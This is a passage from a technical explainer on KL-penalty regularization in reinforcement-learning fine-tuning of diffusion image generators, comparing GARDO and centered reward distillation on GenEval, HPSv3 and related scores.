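Longer runs could separate the two explanations. If the β = 0.01 run continued until its GenEval score and KL divergence stopped changing, a plateau well below 0.95 would point to a different endpoint, at least for that network and optimizer. A rise to 0.95 would show that the penalty had mainly slowed training. He and colleagues report about 49 seconds per step on eight GPUs, so another 4,000 steps would take a little over two days. The team would also need to compare image quality at equal GenEval scores. If the HPSv3 advantage vanished as the GenEval score rose, that would also suggest the penalty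 had mainly slowed training, whereas a lasting advantage would mean it had led to different high-scoring images.

### How GARDO loosens the penalty

He and colleagues' own method applies the KL penalty only to images that look suspicious. Initially, these are the 10% whose task reward ranks highest relative to their rankings by two other models, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. The method also resets the reference to the current policy whenever the KL loss passes 0.0001, and after 100 steps at the latest. It multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by that image's distance from the most similar image in its group, to reward good images more when they are unusual.

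With resets this frequent, β = 0.04 does not hold the policy near the original model. A run of 2,000 steps has about 20 or more stages. By the β/k rule, 20 completed stages would reduce the effective weight to 0.002 even if every image carried the penalty, so the fast rise in reward is unsurprising. The longer text run also shows no limit on drift. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, its text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. The resets let the policy keep trading quality for reward, although slowly.

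The diversity term is an endpoint setting because it changes what the model is rewarded for. It raised HPSv3 on GenEval from 8.61 to 9.27 and the diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95 (it was 21.84 before training). But the diversity score uses the same image features as the bonus, so the method directly optimized part of this increase. GARDO also uses ImageReward and the aesthetic score to choose which images to penalize, so they are weak evidence of quality on unseen measures. HPSv3 is a fairer test. GARDO's HPSv3 score on GenEval was well above those of the runs without a penalty but below those of the original model and the run with β = 0.01. GARDO therefore improved the trade-off at 2,000 steps but did not remove it.

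In these runs, He and colleagues give all images in a group the same starting noise, which makes it part of the prompt in practice as well as in theory. GRPO then compares only images with the same starting noise, so the differences it learns from come entirely from noise added later.

### When the reference is weak

All these runs use the pretrained model as a reference to stay close to, but how good a reference it is depends on how the team samples from it. Most image generators rely on *classifier-free guidance*, which exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Guidance greatly improves the images but requires extra computation, so some fine-tuning methods leave it out. The reference is then a much weaker model than the one people use.

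Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, warn that a strong penalty towards the unguided model pulls training towards poor images. A high reward does not prevent this, because the tilted distribution keeps the reference's proportions among images with equal rewards. If only 30% of the unguided model's correct images look good, only 30% of the correct images at the endpoint will look good for any β, even when the task score is perfect. Raising β also weakens the preference for correct images.

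One method penalizes the policy's distance from the guided version of the pretrained model, while the policy runs without guidance. With no reward, this penalty would teach the policy to imitate the guided model. It compares the two models' predictions on randomly noised images, so it only approximates a KL divergence.

At the tilted distribution, the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus an unknown constant for each prompt. The reward part of the method removes this constant by subtracting the group's average from both the rewards and the log-ratios, then fits the centred log-ratios to the centred rewards. The reference in this part is a slowly updated average of the policy's own parameters, so the method has two penalties, one towards this moving model and one towards the fixed, guided model. As in the update with two KL penalties, only the fixed model should determine where the run settles,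 provided that training converges and the approximations hold.

In the team's finite runs, training on the text task was faster when the moving reference followed the policy too quickly, but the divergence from the original model became unstable and the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds. A stronger penalty for diverging from the guided model slowed training and usually gave better images.

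Zhu and colleagues also multiply the weight of the fixed penalty by each image's reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. This keeps successful images close to the guided model while letting failed ones change freely. Once nearly all images succeed, the penalty is near full weight, so the adjustment should affect the pace of training more than its endpoint. In their test, it sped up training with little loss of quality.

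The complete method reached 0.93 on GenEval. The table compares it with published or reproduced results for other methods on the same base model.

| Method | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 |
| Centered reward distillation | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |

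On text drawing, DiffusionNFT had the higher task score, 0.97 to 0.92, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81, compared with 0.87 for Zhu and colleagues' method. The methods compared differ in several ways, so these results don't isolate the benefit of the guided reference. When Zhu and colleagues added mild guidance while sampling from the tuned model, GenEval stayed at 0.93 and the preference-model scores rose further. They attribute the rise partly to the policy's incomplete imitation of the guided model during training.
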